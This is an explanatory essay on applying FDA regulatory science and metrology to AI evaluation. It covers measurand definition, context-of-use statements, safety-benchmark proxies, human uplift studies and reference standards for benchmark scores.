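# Regulatory science as a model for measuring and evaluating AI

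## Regulatory science, metrology and the case for applying them to AI

Regulatory science is the research that produces the tests, models, reference materials and standards that regulators use to judge products. The term is mainly associated with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, medical devices and much of the food supply. Regulatory science takes much of its method from metrology, the science of measurement, which covers how to specify a quantity, check an instrument against a trusted reference and state the possible error in a result. Researchers and at least one large technology company have argued that the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) should draw on both fields. Developers and governments already use test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release, but the tests have been checked less than everyday measuring instruments such as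 supermarket scales.

### Regulatory science at the FDA

The FDA's strategic plan *Advancing Regulatory Science at FDA* (2011) defines regulatory science as the science of developing "new tools, standards, and approaches" for assessing the safety, efficacy, quality and performance of the products the agency regulates. The definition was not yet settled at the time. The Institute of Medicine's *Defining Regulatory Science* (2011) found no official definition from any US regulator and instead collected informal ones, all of which linked science to policy to serve public health.

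Regulatory science is distinct from basic research, though people often confuse the two. According to the FDA's *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science*, companies concentrate on developing products, universities on the underlying science, and the agency's own research on the test methods and models needed for evaluation. For example, some gene therapies use an adenovirus, a relative of the common cold virus, to carry genes into a patient's cells. A biologist may study how the virus enters the cell, and a company may build a treatment from it. When safety problems appeared with these viruses, the FDA worked with industry and other government bodies on a reference standard for characterising them, so that different laboratories could compare their measurements.

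Regulatory science is also distinct from the power to approve a product. The FDA describes its research as a public good that anyone can use, while the agency must judge independently whether each product meets the standard. But the approval power affects the evidence companies produce. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, calls the agency a "veto player" in Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast series on what AI can learn from other industries. He argues that without the veto, companies would run fewer randomised trials and the evidence about drugs would be weaker. If he is right, a field that adopts the FDA's methods without a similar veto loses one of the main reasons companies had to use them.

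Regulatory science grew out of a complaint that drug developers were using outdated evaluation tools. Applications for new drugs had begun to fall in 2000 although spending on biomedical research was rising, and a compound entering its first human trials had an estimated 8% chance of reaching the market, down from a historical 14%. The FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004), known as the Critical Path report, attributed much of the problem to evaluation. Discovery had advanced, but developers were still judging new candidates with "the tools and concepts of the last century". The agency called for a third kind of research, alongside basic research and translational research (which moves discoveries into the clinic). This critical path research would produce publicly available assays, standards, computer models and trial endpoints.

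The report cited some existing successes. FDA statisticians had found a way to control for disagreement among readers of medical images, which let companies shrink trials of imaging devices by as much as 60%. The agency had also accepted CD4 immune cell counts, and later the amount of virus in the blood, as evidence that an HIV drug worked. Some drugs then went from first human use to market in three and a half years. The FDA was arguing for more research of the kind it does, so its figures need some care. For example, it reported that devices in areas with published FDA guidance were almost twice as likely to win approval at the first review. The guidance may have caused that, or the agency may write guidance for the devices it understands best.

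In February 2010 the FDA launched its Advancing Regulatory Science Initiative, which built on the Critical Path work, according to the agency's *Science and Research Special Topics*. The 2011 plan set out eight priority areas, including toxicology, manufacturing, food safety and consumer behaviour. At that time the FDA conceded that many toxicology models that regulators had relied on for decades remained of uncertain predictive accuracy and needed checking against records of actual harm.

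### From a shop scale to the kilogram

A grocery scale is a good example for learning the vocabulary of metrology. *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the chain of checks behind one. NIST is the US measurement laboratory, and its work now includes AI.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the field's international vocabulary, defines a measurand as the quantity "intended to be measured". A specification of the measurand has to cover the state of the thing being measured as well as the kind of quantity. When a shop sells olives by weight, for example, the measurand is the weight of the olives without the tub. For frozen shrimp, it is the weight without the ice, so inspectors thaw the packets. A shop with a perfectly accurate scale could still overcharge for the shrimp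 if nobody had decided whether to count the ice.

To test the scale, the inspector loads it with metal weights of known value, usually in steps of one, two and five pounds up to the scale's capacity, and compares the reading with the load. Calibration is a comparison like this against a reference, recorded with its possible error. The inspector's weights also drift, through wear and moisture, so a state laboratory periodically compares them with a better set that stays indoors. The laboratory calibrates that set against reference weights from NIST, which compares those with its national standard for the kilogram. The better weight at each level is the reference standard for the one below. Until 2019 the chain ended at a cylinder of platinum and iridium. Because such cylinders can gain or lose tiny amounts of mass, scientists now define the kilogram through a constant of nature.

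No comparison is exact, so a measurement is stated with an uncertainty, the range within which the true value probably lies. Uncertainty grows at every step down the chain, since each copy carries the uncertainty of the one above and adds its own. How much is acceptable depends on the use. An error of a hundredth of a pound costs ten dollars on truffles at $1,000 a pound and next to nothing on bananas. A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with the uncertainty known at each link. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021), in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy*, warn that traceability alone does not make a measurement good enough for its purpose, and that owning an instrument calibrated at NIST does not by itself make the owner's results traceable.

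Four kinds of organisation share the work:

- A measurement institute such as NIST maintains the references and calibrates other people's standards against them. It does not certify the results that others go on to produce, as Possolo and colleagues stress.
- A regulator sets or enforces the legal requirement. For scales this is the state inspector, and for drugs the FDA. The two international measurement bodies behind BIPM and OIML's *World Metrology Day* (2026) likewise give enforcement to separate legal metrology authorities.
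- An accredited laboratory has shown an independent body that it can competently carry out named tests. Accreditation gives it no power to approve a product, though a regulator may take accreditation into account when deciding whether to trust its data. State weights laboratories pass a comparable review. In NIST's *Certificate of Metrological Traceability* for Washington State, the grounds include documented uncertainties, completed training and proficiency tests.
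- A manufacturer makes the product and often does much of the testing. An instrument company may send its own reference to NIST for calibration and then use it to calibrate the units it sells. Drug companies, rather than the FDA, run the clinical trials.

An AI developer often does several of these jobs at once. It builds the model, chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the scores.

### How an AI model is evaluated today

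A developer who wants to know how well a language model does mathematics usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as 500 problems with known answers. Software called a test harness gives the model each problem in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, sets which tools the model may use and how long it may work, and records the responses. Well-known harnesses include EleutherAI's evaluation harness, Stanford's HELM and the British government's Inspect. A grader then judges each response. The grader may be a human expert, a second AI model or a program that compares the final answer with a key. Finally, the harness combines the grades into a score, such as 82% for 410 correct answers out of 500.

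In the grocery counter analogy, the model is the produce, and the benchmark, harness and grader together make up the scale. That scale can be very sensitive to its setup. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, collects examples from 2022 to early 2024 in its essay *We need a Science of Evals*. One group of researchers found that small changes in prompt format moved the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported shifts of about five points from changes as slight as relabelling answer options from (A) to (1).

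The testing method can even determine which model scores higher. In 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using a new way of sampling and selecting answers. When both models instead gave 32 reasoned answers to each question and the majority answer counted, GPT-4 scored higher. Days after Google's announcement, Microsoft published another prompting method that raised GPT-4's score above Google's headline result. One reader of the essay objected that a moderate amount of extra training on similar questions would greatly reduce sensitivity to formatting. That may well be true, but it would not settle the MMLU dispute, because each side had found a better way of drawing out what its model could do.

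Such tests also take far more money and computing time than they used to. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that a single run of HELM on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours.

### The argument for borrowing from other fields

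Weidinger and colleagues, who come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, say that to count as a science, evaluation should have theories that yield testable hypotheses and instruments whose results are consistent and hold up outside the test, and should refine both over time. They contrast this with quickly building benchmarks that are expected to be of little use within months.

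Weidinger and colleagues draw their evidence from history. Testing before release had not been enough to make COVID-19 vaccination rules final. A US database of suspected side effects from actual use helped to reveal heart inflammation after vaccination, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for boys and young men aged 12 to 17. By December 2023, in contrast, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with a system. History also shows measurement improving over time. Early thermometers gave different readings, and the effort to reconcile them improved both the instruments and the understanding of temperature. Car safety regulators first focused on bad drivers, then on how well cars protect their occupants, and later also on pedestrians. Weidinger and colleagues expect a concept like misinformation to be refined in the same way. They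 would break it into the accuracy of a model's statements, whether people believe them and how they spread, each of which needs its own kind of study.

They also argue that this work needs institutions to carry it, and they point to the US road safety agency and an estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. That number is weaker support than it looks. It reflects design standards, recalls and enforcement together, and nobody can read from it how much better measurement contributed. (The paper also ties the founding of the FDA to a law of 1938, where the agency itself gives 1906.)

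An April 2025 conference on research priorities for AI safety led to a more specific request for metrology. It had more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), states that metrology has only recently entered AI risk assessment and that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Scores may reflect test-taking skill more than the ability being tested, may not carry over to real use, and may miss abstract targets such as deception altogether. Insurance mathematics, the usual source of numerical risk estimates, works for losses with a price and can miss risks that arise from several causes acting together.

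They expect better measurement to allow smaller safety margins. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of hacking skill. If the score could be off by 15 points either way, a cautious company must act at 35%. If it could be off by only three, the company can wait until 47%. Better measurement would help developers as well as regulators, and it would make comparisons between models more reliable.

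In December 2024 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered outside experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, and commissioned a case study on each field. Microsoft Research's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) summarizes the results. Aviation, nuclear power, drugs and medical devices all have strict testing before release, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and banking more often use tests to identify risks than to trigger enforcement. The experts agreed that early choices about a testing regime are hard to undo. Based on these findings, Microsoft called for exact specification of what a test measures, common standards for running it and clear expectations about how results should inform decisions. Microsoft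 sells AI and would be subject to any such regime, so its interest in flexible rules deserves somewhat less weight. Its call for exact specification is harder to attribute to self-interest, because it would expose the company's own tests to challenge.

### What drugs and units have that AI models lack

The main doubt about applying these methods to AI concerns the measurand, the quantity being measured. The FDA approves a drug only for an indication, meaning a named disease, and the approval also covers dose, frequency and route of administration. Carpenter told Microsoft Research that trials have to supply evidence on all of these. Measurements of weight have an even firmer basis, because every scale in the country can be checked against the kilogram. A general-purpose AI model has no indication, and there is no unit of reasoning or deceptiveness for calibrating a benchmark.

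Chad Atalla, an applied scientist at Microsoft Research, illustrates the change with an older kind of system that identifies the colour of a traffic light in a picture. Every picture has a right answer, so counting errors is enough. With a chatbot, "we don't know exactly what task they're supposed to be carrying out", and two people may mean different things by a claim that it reasons as well as a human. Weidinger and colleagues, who favour borrowing from other fields, concede that designers deliberately leave these systems open-ended, which pushes evaluators towards vague targets like general intelligence, and that the same input can produce different outputs. Varying outputs are the easier problem, because metrologists have long dealt with instruments whose readings scatter, but repeating a measurement doesn't help when nobody has defined the quantity being measured.

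Atalla answers that education research, political science and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits) have worked for decades on abstract and disputed concepts with no physical anchor. Another answer is to wait until a model has a particular use. In genome editing and nanoscience, according to Microsoft Research, experts found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract and easier once they had a particular application in mind. A model built into an email program has known users and a known task, which is at least something like a medical indication.

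This works less well for the dangers that worry governments most. Someone who wants help with a weapon will not keep to the uses a developer intended, so a test for that danger must measure what the model could do for anyone who uses it. Apollo Research notes that such evaluations are often meant to find the upper limit of a model's ability. A commenter on its essay saw this as a basic difference from aviation, where tests establish a lower limit. An aircraft maker has to show that a plane can safely fly a given distance, without having to prove that no pilot could make it fly further by any technique.

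## Defining what an evaluation measures and which decision it serves

An evaluator can define a measurand for a particular concern about a general-purpose model, but not for the model as a whole. For example, one concern is that a model could help a novice attack a computer network. Stated so broadly, this concern could be tested in very different ways by two laboratories. One might recruit office workers as novices, and the other computer science students. One might count a stolen password as a successful attack, while the other requires control of every machine. They might also disagree about what counts as help, since a novice with a search engine can already do some damage.

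An evaluator has to specify the measurand, which is the exact quantity being measured. In a cybersecurity evaluation, it could be the share of adults without security training who gain administrator control of a specified test network within ten hours with the model's help, minus the share who do so with only a search engine. If 12% succeed with the model and 5% without it, the result is seven percentage points. That result alone is not enough to decide what to do. A developer deciding whether to release the model may need a different quantity from an insurer setting premiums, so the evaluator also has to write down which decision the evaluation serves.

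### Writing a context-of-use statement

The FDA asks for a statement of the context of use when someone wants it to accept a new tool for testing medical devices, such as a laboratory test, a computer model or a patient questionnaire. FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023) says this statement "fully and clearly describes" how people will use the tool and for what purpose in developing a device. The statement also sets the conditions and boundaries of that use. The tool's developer also proposes performance criteria, such as accuracy, sensitivity and consistency across sites and operators, and acceptance criteria, which set how good the performance has to be. Once the FDA has qualified the tool, its reviewers should accept results from the tool within that context without checking again whether the tool is suitable.

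A statement for an AI evaluation needs more detail about what is being tested, because a small change in settings can change the score. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), a full description includes the capability being tested and why, the model's name and version, the means of access, the settings, the auxiliary tools and the computing budget. It also includes the prompts, the scoring criterion, the metric and any baseline for comparison. The table below combines several of these items with the FDA's elements for an invented cyber evaluation in which the model works alone.

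| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool | 50 network intrusion tasks, version 1.2, with automatic scoring |
| Model | Model M, release candidate of 1 November 2026, without its refusal safeguards |
| Harness | Inspect, with a command line, no internet access and eight hours per attempt |
| Measured quantity | Share of attempts, at five per task, that end in administrator control |
| Decision | Whether the developer must run a controlled study with novices before release |
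| Threshold | The study is compulsory if the score, allowing for its uncertainty, could be 20% or more |
| Excluded uses | Proof that the model is safe; rankings of developers; estimates of help to trained attackers; results for later versions or other tools |

The model runs without safeguards because attackers may find a way around them. With the safeguards on, the same tasks would measure what an ordinary customer can get from the model, which is useful for a different decision. The developer uses the 20% threshold to decide how to act on the score. The acceptance criteria are separate and concern the quality of the test, for example whether two laboratories get scores within three points of each other.

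The first use is excluded because the score covers only one route to harm. A low score lets the developer skip the study, but a model that fails to complete an intrusion could still write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The developer needs other evidence about that risk.

### Construct validity

A precisely defined quantity can still be the wrong one to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Keller, Steed and Bergman give an example in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), which evaluates leading models. People make claims about a model's mathematical reasoning, while the benchmark records its accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

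A model's accuracy on a maths test can overstate or understate its ability to reason. A model may reproduce an answer from its training data, or try values until one fits, and earn full marks with little reasoning. Another may reason correctly but lose the mark for writing a fraction where the answer key has a decimal. An evaluator can check for reasoning by changing the numbers in familiar problems, writing new problems or asking mathematicians to grade the working. The evaluator can also claim to measure only accuracy, which is enough for some decisions. For example, a school that wants software to check homework answers needs to know how accurate it is on homework, but doesn't need to know whether it reasons.

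The cyber evaluation has the same weakness. Its tasks have a definite end point, which makes them easy to score, but the test networks have no staff watching for intruders. On a real network, staff may cut off an attacker who makes a mistake they notice. A score of 30% therefore supports a claim about unwatched test networks, but a claim about attacks on companies needs further evidence.

Keller and colleagues list 21 open questions across ten areas, one of which is construct validity. They describe the list as an initial selection.

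| Area | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | How to choose targets and metrics, and how to tell best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability |
| Generalisation | How well results before release predict function, risk and impact afterwards |
| Benchmark design | How to build and grade benchmarks, and how to detect test questions in training data |
| New instruments | When to use a model's reasoning or internal activity as evidence, and when to let one AI system judge another |
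| Uncertainty | How to identify, quantify and report the sources of error |
| Baselines | Which human or other non-AI performance to compare with |
| Comparison | How to combine results, rank models and resolve conflicts between benchmarks |
| Reporting | What evaluators and benchmark developers should disclose |
| Downstream outcomes | How to measure the effects of AI, and of safeguards, on what people go on to do |
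| Consultation | How to involve users, subject experts and the public |

Standard statistical methods can handle much of the uncertainty problem, and better reporting mostly takes effort and a willingness to disclose. Testing whether results generalise is harder because it requires data from after release, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time those data arrive.

### Proxies for safety

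Safety tests involve more steps between the concept being measured and the score than mathematics tests do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. A benchmark's designers first turn an abstract concept such as harmfulness into a set of prompts. They then reduce the model's responses to a score, such as the share of prompts it refuses. The refusal rate is a proxy for the model's behaviour on those prompts, which are themselves a proxy for harm in the world.

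The review found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude joke the same as a working weapon design if both break the rule. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. About two-thirds tested single exchanges, although a determined user can spread a request over many messages. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative.

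They propose to bring scores closer to real exposure by multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that fall into that category. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with query data from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones, which looks like a modest difference. But sexual requests were over a hundred times as common in the conversations. The formula gives about one unrefused self-harm query per 100,000 queries of all kinds and about 900 unrefused sexual ones. (The paper prints 120 for sexual content and 1,150 for violence and extremism, but its own inputs give about 900 and 150.)

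Multiplying by the prevalence of requests is a useful correction for common, moderate harms. It works badly for the network attack, where requests may be very rare and a single success could do serious damage. The danger would look negligible unless the evaluator also multiplied by the damage, and estimates of that damage are poor.

### Surrogate endpoints and uplift studies

Medicine has long relied on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival. For example, the FDA accepted CD4 counts as a surrogate endpoint in HIV trials. The FDA's guidance on device tools also describes intermediate endpoints, which have some value of their own. In heart failure trials, for example, researchers sometimes measure how much exercise a patient can tolerate. Patients benefit from being able to do more even if they live no longer, and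 the improvement may also be a reason to expect a better final outcome.

Surrogates can also mislead, even when they predict the outcome of interest. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989.

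A benchmark is a surrogate in this sense when people use it to judge what a model will enable others to do. The invented cyber score measures a model working alone, while the concern is what a novice could do with it. The score may overstate the danger, because a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to follow a correct instruction. It may also understate the danger, because a person can notice and fix a small mistake that would have stopped the model.

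A human uplift study directly measures how a model's help affects people's performance. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and compare the results. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running such trials. The solutions they document include standardised task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure. Both would make it easier to repeat a study on a new model and attribute any difference in results to the model. According to Paskov and colleagues, uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about the governance and deployment of the most advanced systems.

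*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) bases its guidelines on four kinds of validity from the social sciences. For the novice study, statistical validity means that the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, and internal validity means that the model caused the gap. If people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, for example, the study will underestimate how much the model helps. Construct validity means that the task represents a network attack, and external validity means that the result holds for other novices and networks. A fifth principle covers transparency and repeatability.

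NIST is drafting guidance for these studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, opened the first public draft of SP 2400-801 for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) An earlier draft, AI 800-2, covers surrogate measures, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in that area as "only beginning to emerge". According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the benchmark draft advises evaluators to define their objectives first. It describes automated benchmarks as suitable for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers and less suitable where people take part. By that standard, an automated benchmark could test whether a model can break into a specified machine, but would poorly measure how much the model helps a novice.

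An uplift study measures the final outcome only indirectly. Volunteers attack a test network with permission and without fear of arrest, and the study does not measure how many people would try a real attack. In medical terms, it is closer to measuring exercise tolerance than survival. It also takes longer than a benchmark run and needs many volunteers, so developers are unlikely to repeat it for every version of a model. They therefore have good reason to use a benchmark as a first screen, provided it predicts the results of uplift studies.

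Showing that it does takes two kinds of evidence. The FDA distinguishes a blood pressure cuff from blood pressure itself. To qualify a test, it assesses how well the test measures the biological quantity and how strongly that quantity supports the proposed use. Evaluators would likewise have to show that the cyber benchmark reliably measures a model's unaided hacking skill. They would also have to show that this skill predicts how much novices gain, and a 20% threshold is an informed guess until they have tested this with uplift studies on several models, both weak and strong.

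### Whether a general-purpose model can have a context of use

A model with no fixed purpose has nothing like a drug's indication, but it may still have a context of use. In its draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), NIST accepts that uses vary widely and sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to design an assessment around its own objectives. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

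The FDA distinguishes a drug's indication from a measuring tool's context of use, and the objection conflates them. Any manufacturer can use a qualified tool within its context of use. The people responsible for a general-purpose model still make specific decisions, such as whether to release it, restrict access or add a safeguard, and each decision can have its own evaluation and statement.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows how much the decision matters. They tested how three chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental health scenarios, including suicide attempts, with an AI grader that matched an expert's exact rating on 77% of a sample of 30 items. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%. After weighting by estimated use and severity, the potential harm for the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large, mainly because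 far more teenagers use it. Dividing the estimates by the number of conversations reverses the order, at roughly 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for the Anthropic one. A health agency with money to work with one company would want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. (Yu and colleagues warn that these estimates rest on rough proxies and do not count actual injuries.)

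So the reply succeeds for decisions that someone has already identified. It does not help with dangers that nobody has thought of, because nobody can write a statement for them. Yu and colleagues counted only two benchmarks out of 210 that tested for entirely unforeseen failures. Finding such failures requires open-ended exploration, which can suggest what to measure next without producing a comparable score. Also, if every organisation designs its own assessment, buyers and regulators cannot compare results, so common decisions still need shared tests.

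### Social science or metrology

Researchers also disagree about which discipline should guide the definition. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge. They adapted a four-level framework from political science. The first level is the background concept, the broad and often conflicting ideas that people attach to a word such as "fairness". Researchers turn this into a systematised concept, an explicit definition for the purpose at hand. They use that definition to build a measurement instrument, such as a benchmark with grading rules, which produces the measurements. Many AI evaluations skip the systematised concept, so critics have no written definition to dispute.

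Metrologists also begin with a definition, but they usually expect the quantity to have a value that different laboratories can approximate. Yu and colleagues take this view when they compare safety scores with temperature scales, which use fixed physical reference points such as the freezing of water. They complain that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. But they also write that when demographic groups systematically disagree about how harmful something is, the disagreement is "signal, not noise".

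The two views differ mainly in how they treat disagreement. When two doctors disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, at least one of them is wrong, and statisticians can treat the difference as error. But two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both have judged carefully, using different standards. Averaging their ratings produces a precise number but hides the choice between those standards.

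The social science view is therefore more convincing for the first step, even in the cyber case. Someone has to judge who counts as a novice and which attacks matter, and no measurement can replace that judgment. Once the definition is fixed, whether a volunteer gained administrator control is close to a matter of fact, and metrology has the better methods for repeating the measurement and stating its error. For a concept such as manipulation or fairness, the dispute over the definition continues into grading, because graders have to apply that definition to every response. Evaluators may do better to report several scores under different definitions than to seek a single true value.

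### Signs of a poor definition

Some warning signs appear before anyone runs the model. If two competent teams read the same statement of the measurand and disagree about which attempts count as successes, the statement is too loose. If the developer would release the model whatever the score, the evaluation serves no decision. Setting the threshold after seeing the result is also a bad sign, because the threshold can then be chosen so that almost any model passes.

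Other signs appear only once people use the results. A press release may describe correct answers as "reasoning", or a sales team may present a low score on the cyber tasks as proof of safety, which the statement excludes. Benchmark scores may also rise from one model to the next while novices in controlled studies do no better, which means the benchmark is raising false alarms. It is more dangerous, and harder to notice, if novices gain more from each new model while its score stays below 20%, because the developer in the example will keep skipping the study that would have revealed the problem. The developer can catch this before release only by occasionally running an uplift study on a model below the threshold.

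## Building reference standards and tracing scores to them

Two laboratories can agree on what they are measuring and still get different scores for the same model. To find out which is wrong, they both need to measure something with an agreed value, like the metal weights an inspector uses to check a shop's scale. AI evaluators have no such reference in general use. They could use a secret set of questions or an unaltered old model, but these have weaknesses that a metal weight doesn't.

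### What traceability requires

In the international vocabulary of metrology, JCGM's entry on metrological traceability defines it as a property of a measurement result. A "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" must connect the result to a reference, and each calibration adds to the uncertainty. For AI scores, this would mean the following:

- Only a result can be traceable. A laboratory, an instrument or an organisation cannot be, as Possolo and colleagues stress. A laboratory could make the claim for a score of 71% that it obtained for one model, but not for itself or for its benchmark.
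- The reference can be a unit, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard such as a metal weight. The laboratory also has to state when it used the reference. "MMLU" alone would be too vague, because someone may have corrected the answer key since then.
- Every link in the chain is a recorded comparison. A laboratory that checks its harness against a reference and then replaces the grader has broken the chain until it repeats the check.
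- A score without a stated uncertainty cannot be traceable.

A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, and a count also needs a reference for what is being counted. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in a sample of 100 white cells. The technician needs a standard for what a neutrophil looks like, which the International System of Units doesn't provide. Similarly, a count of 410 correct answers out of 500 depends on a standard for what a correct answer is. The reference for a benchmark therefore has to include the answer key and grading rules as well as the questions.

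### Rockwell hardness

A reference doesn't have to be a constant of nature like the one behind the kilogram. Engineers measure the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, which has only a test procedure behind it. Stanley Rockwell invented the test in 1919 while working in a ball-bearing factory, according to Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, a NIST guide. A machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a light force and measures the depth. It raises the force to fifteen times that level, holds it, returns to the light force and measures the depth again. The hardness number is

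HRC = 100 − h / 0.002 mm

where h is the difference between the two depths. If the diamond ends up 0.08 mm deeper, the hardness is 60. Harder steel lets the diamond in less and gets a higher number.

Only the Rockwell test can measure Rockwell hardness, because the test defines the number. Pressing faster or holding the force for longer can change the result. BIPM, the international bureau that coordinates national measurement institutes, therefore fixes the test conditions in its *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition*. These include the two forces, the angle of the cone (120 degrees), the radius of its tip (0.2 mm) and how long the steps take. When Low wrote the guide, countries had not yet agreed on a definition and used their own.

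NIST has a machine that follows the definition as closely as possible, and uses it to measure steel blocks and certify their average hardness. The newest blocks have nominal values of 25, 45 and 63. *Certification Report for SRM 2810a, 2811a, and 2812a* (Ahure Powell, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST checked the machine's force and depth readings against ordinary physical units. Commercial laboratories use such blocks to calibrate their own machines, then measure other blocks on those machines and sell them to factories. A factory's hardness reading thus traces back through two sets of blocks to NIST's machine and the written procedure.

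The United States had no national hardness standard until the 1990s. The trade magazine Quality Digest reports that commercial hardness blocks at the hard end of the scale differed by as much as one point, and that some companies refused American blocks because they were not traceable. NIST began work on a standard in 1991 and sold its first blocks in 1998. According to Low, American industry's earlier scale differed from NIST's, most of all for hard steel, while NIST's agreed well with those of other countries.

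JCGM gives Rockwell C hardness as its first example of an ordinal quantity, one whose values can be ranked but whose differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Steel rated 60 is harder than steel rated 30, but it isn't twice as hard. Benchmark scores probably have the same limitation when used to measure ability. A model that scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 40%, but that doesn't make it twice as good at mathematics.

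### Candidates for an AI reference

NIST expects a certified reference material to have a value that is stable, accurate, traceable, the same throughout the material and well documented. None of the candidate reference materials for AI meets all of these conditions.

With a sealed question set, one organisation keeps the questions secret and runs every model on them, so that a score of 70% means the same in March as in October. The questions could still leak, because a model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive them, and the developer could record them. Even without seeing the questions, a developer who submits many versions can learn which changes raise the score. A sealed set would therefore need a limit on its uses, as Rockwell hardness blocks do. Each hardness test leaves a dent, nobody can test the same spot twice, and users must discard a full block. Secrecy also prevents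 outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key.

A frozen open model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, would work like a test block. A measurement institute would run the model many times on a specified test and certify its average score. Any laboratory could then download the same weights and check whether it gets the same result. Closed models are unsuitable because the company that runs them can change or withdraw them. Even with the same weights, differences in hardware and software can affect the score. Different chips may add numbers in a different order, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. The certificate would have to specify the hardware or include its effect in the stated uncertainty.

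Testing a frozen model also cannot show that questions have leaked. New models may train on the leaked questions and gain ten points, while the frozen model still scores 70.0 because it no longer learns. For the same reason, laboratories could use published questions to calibrate with the frozen model and keep the sealed ones for new models. The two sets would need similar tasks, or a harness that works well on one might fail on the other.

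A reference harness would fix the test procedure, as the national machine does for hardness, by specifying the prompts, tools, time limits and grader. Keeping the harness the same is difficult because security updates change the software and, if the grader is an AI model, its developer may retire it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, cites work in which changing the AI judge changed the scores given to the same responses. It also notes that a fixed computing budget can understate some models' performance or change how models rank. A harness that never changes may therefore become unfair to models that work best with newer tools or more time.

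Finally, a human baseline would connect scores to something people understand, such as how many intrusion tasks a qualified network engineer completes in eight hours. But human samples change over time. Engineers recruited this year may be better paid or more motivated than those recruited two years ago, and some may secretly use AI. A human baseline is therefore more useful for interpreting a score than for calibrating a laboratory. Costa recommends defining the participants' expertise, giving them the same tools and time as the model, and reporting the uncertainty, and warns against treating one past score as a fixed measure of human performance.

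### When a laboratory misses the certified score

Suppose a frozen model has a certified score of 70.0% on a set of 1,000 questions, with an uncertainty of 0.8 points either way. A laboratory runs the model several times and gets an average of 67.5%, with an uncertainty of 0.9 points. The gap of 2.5 points is larger than even the sum of the two uncertainties, 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The laboratory could add 2.5 points to all its results, or it could look for the fault.

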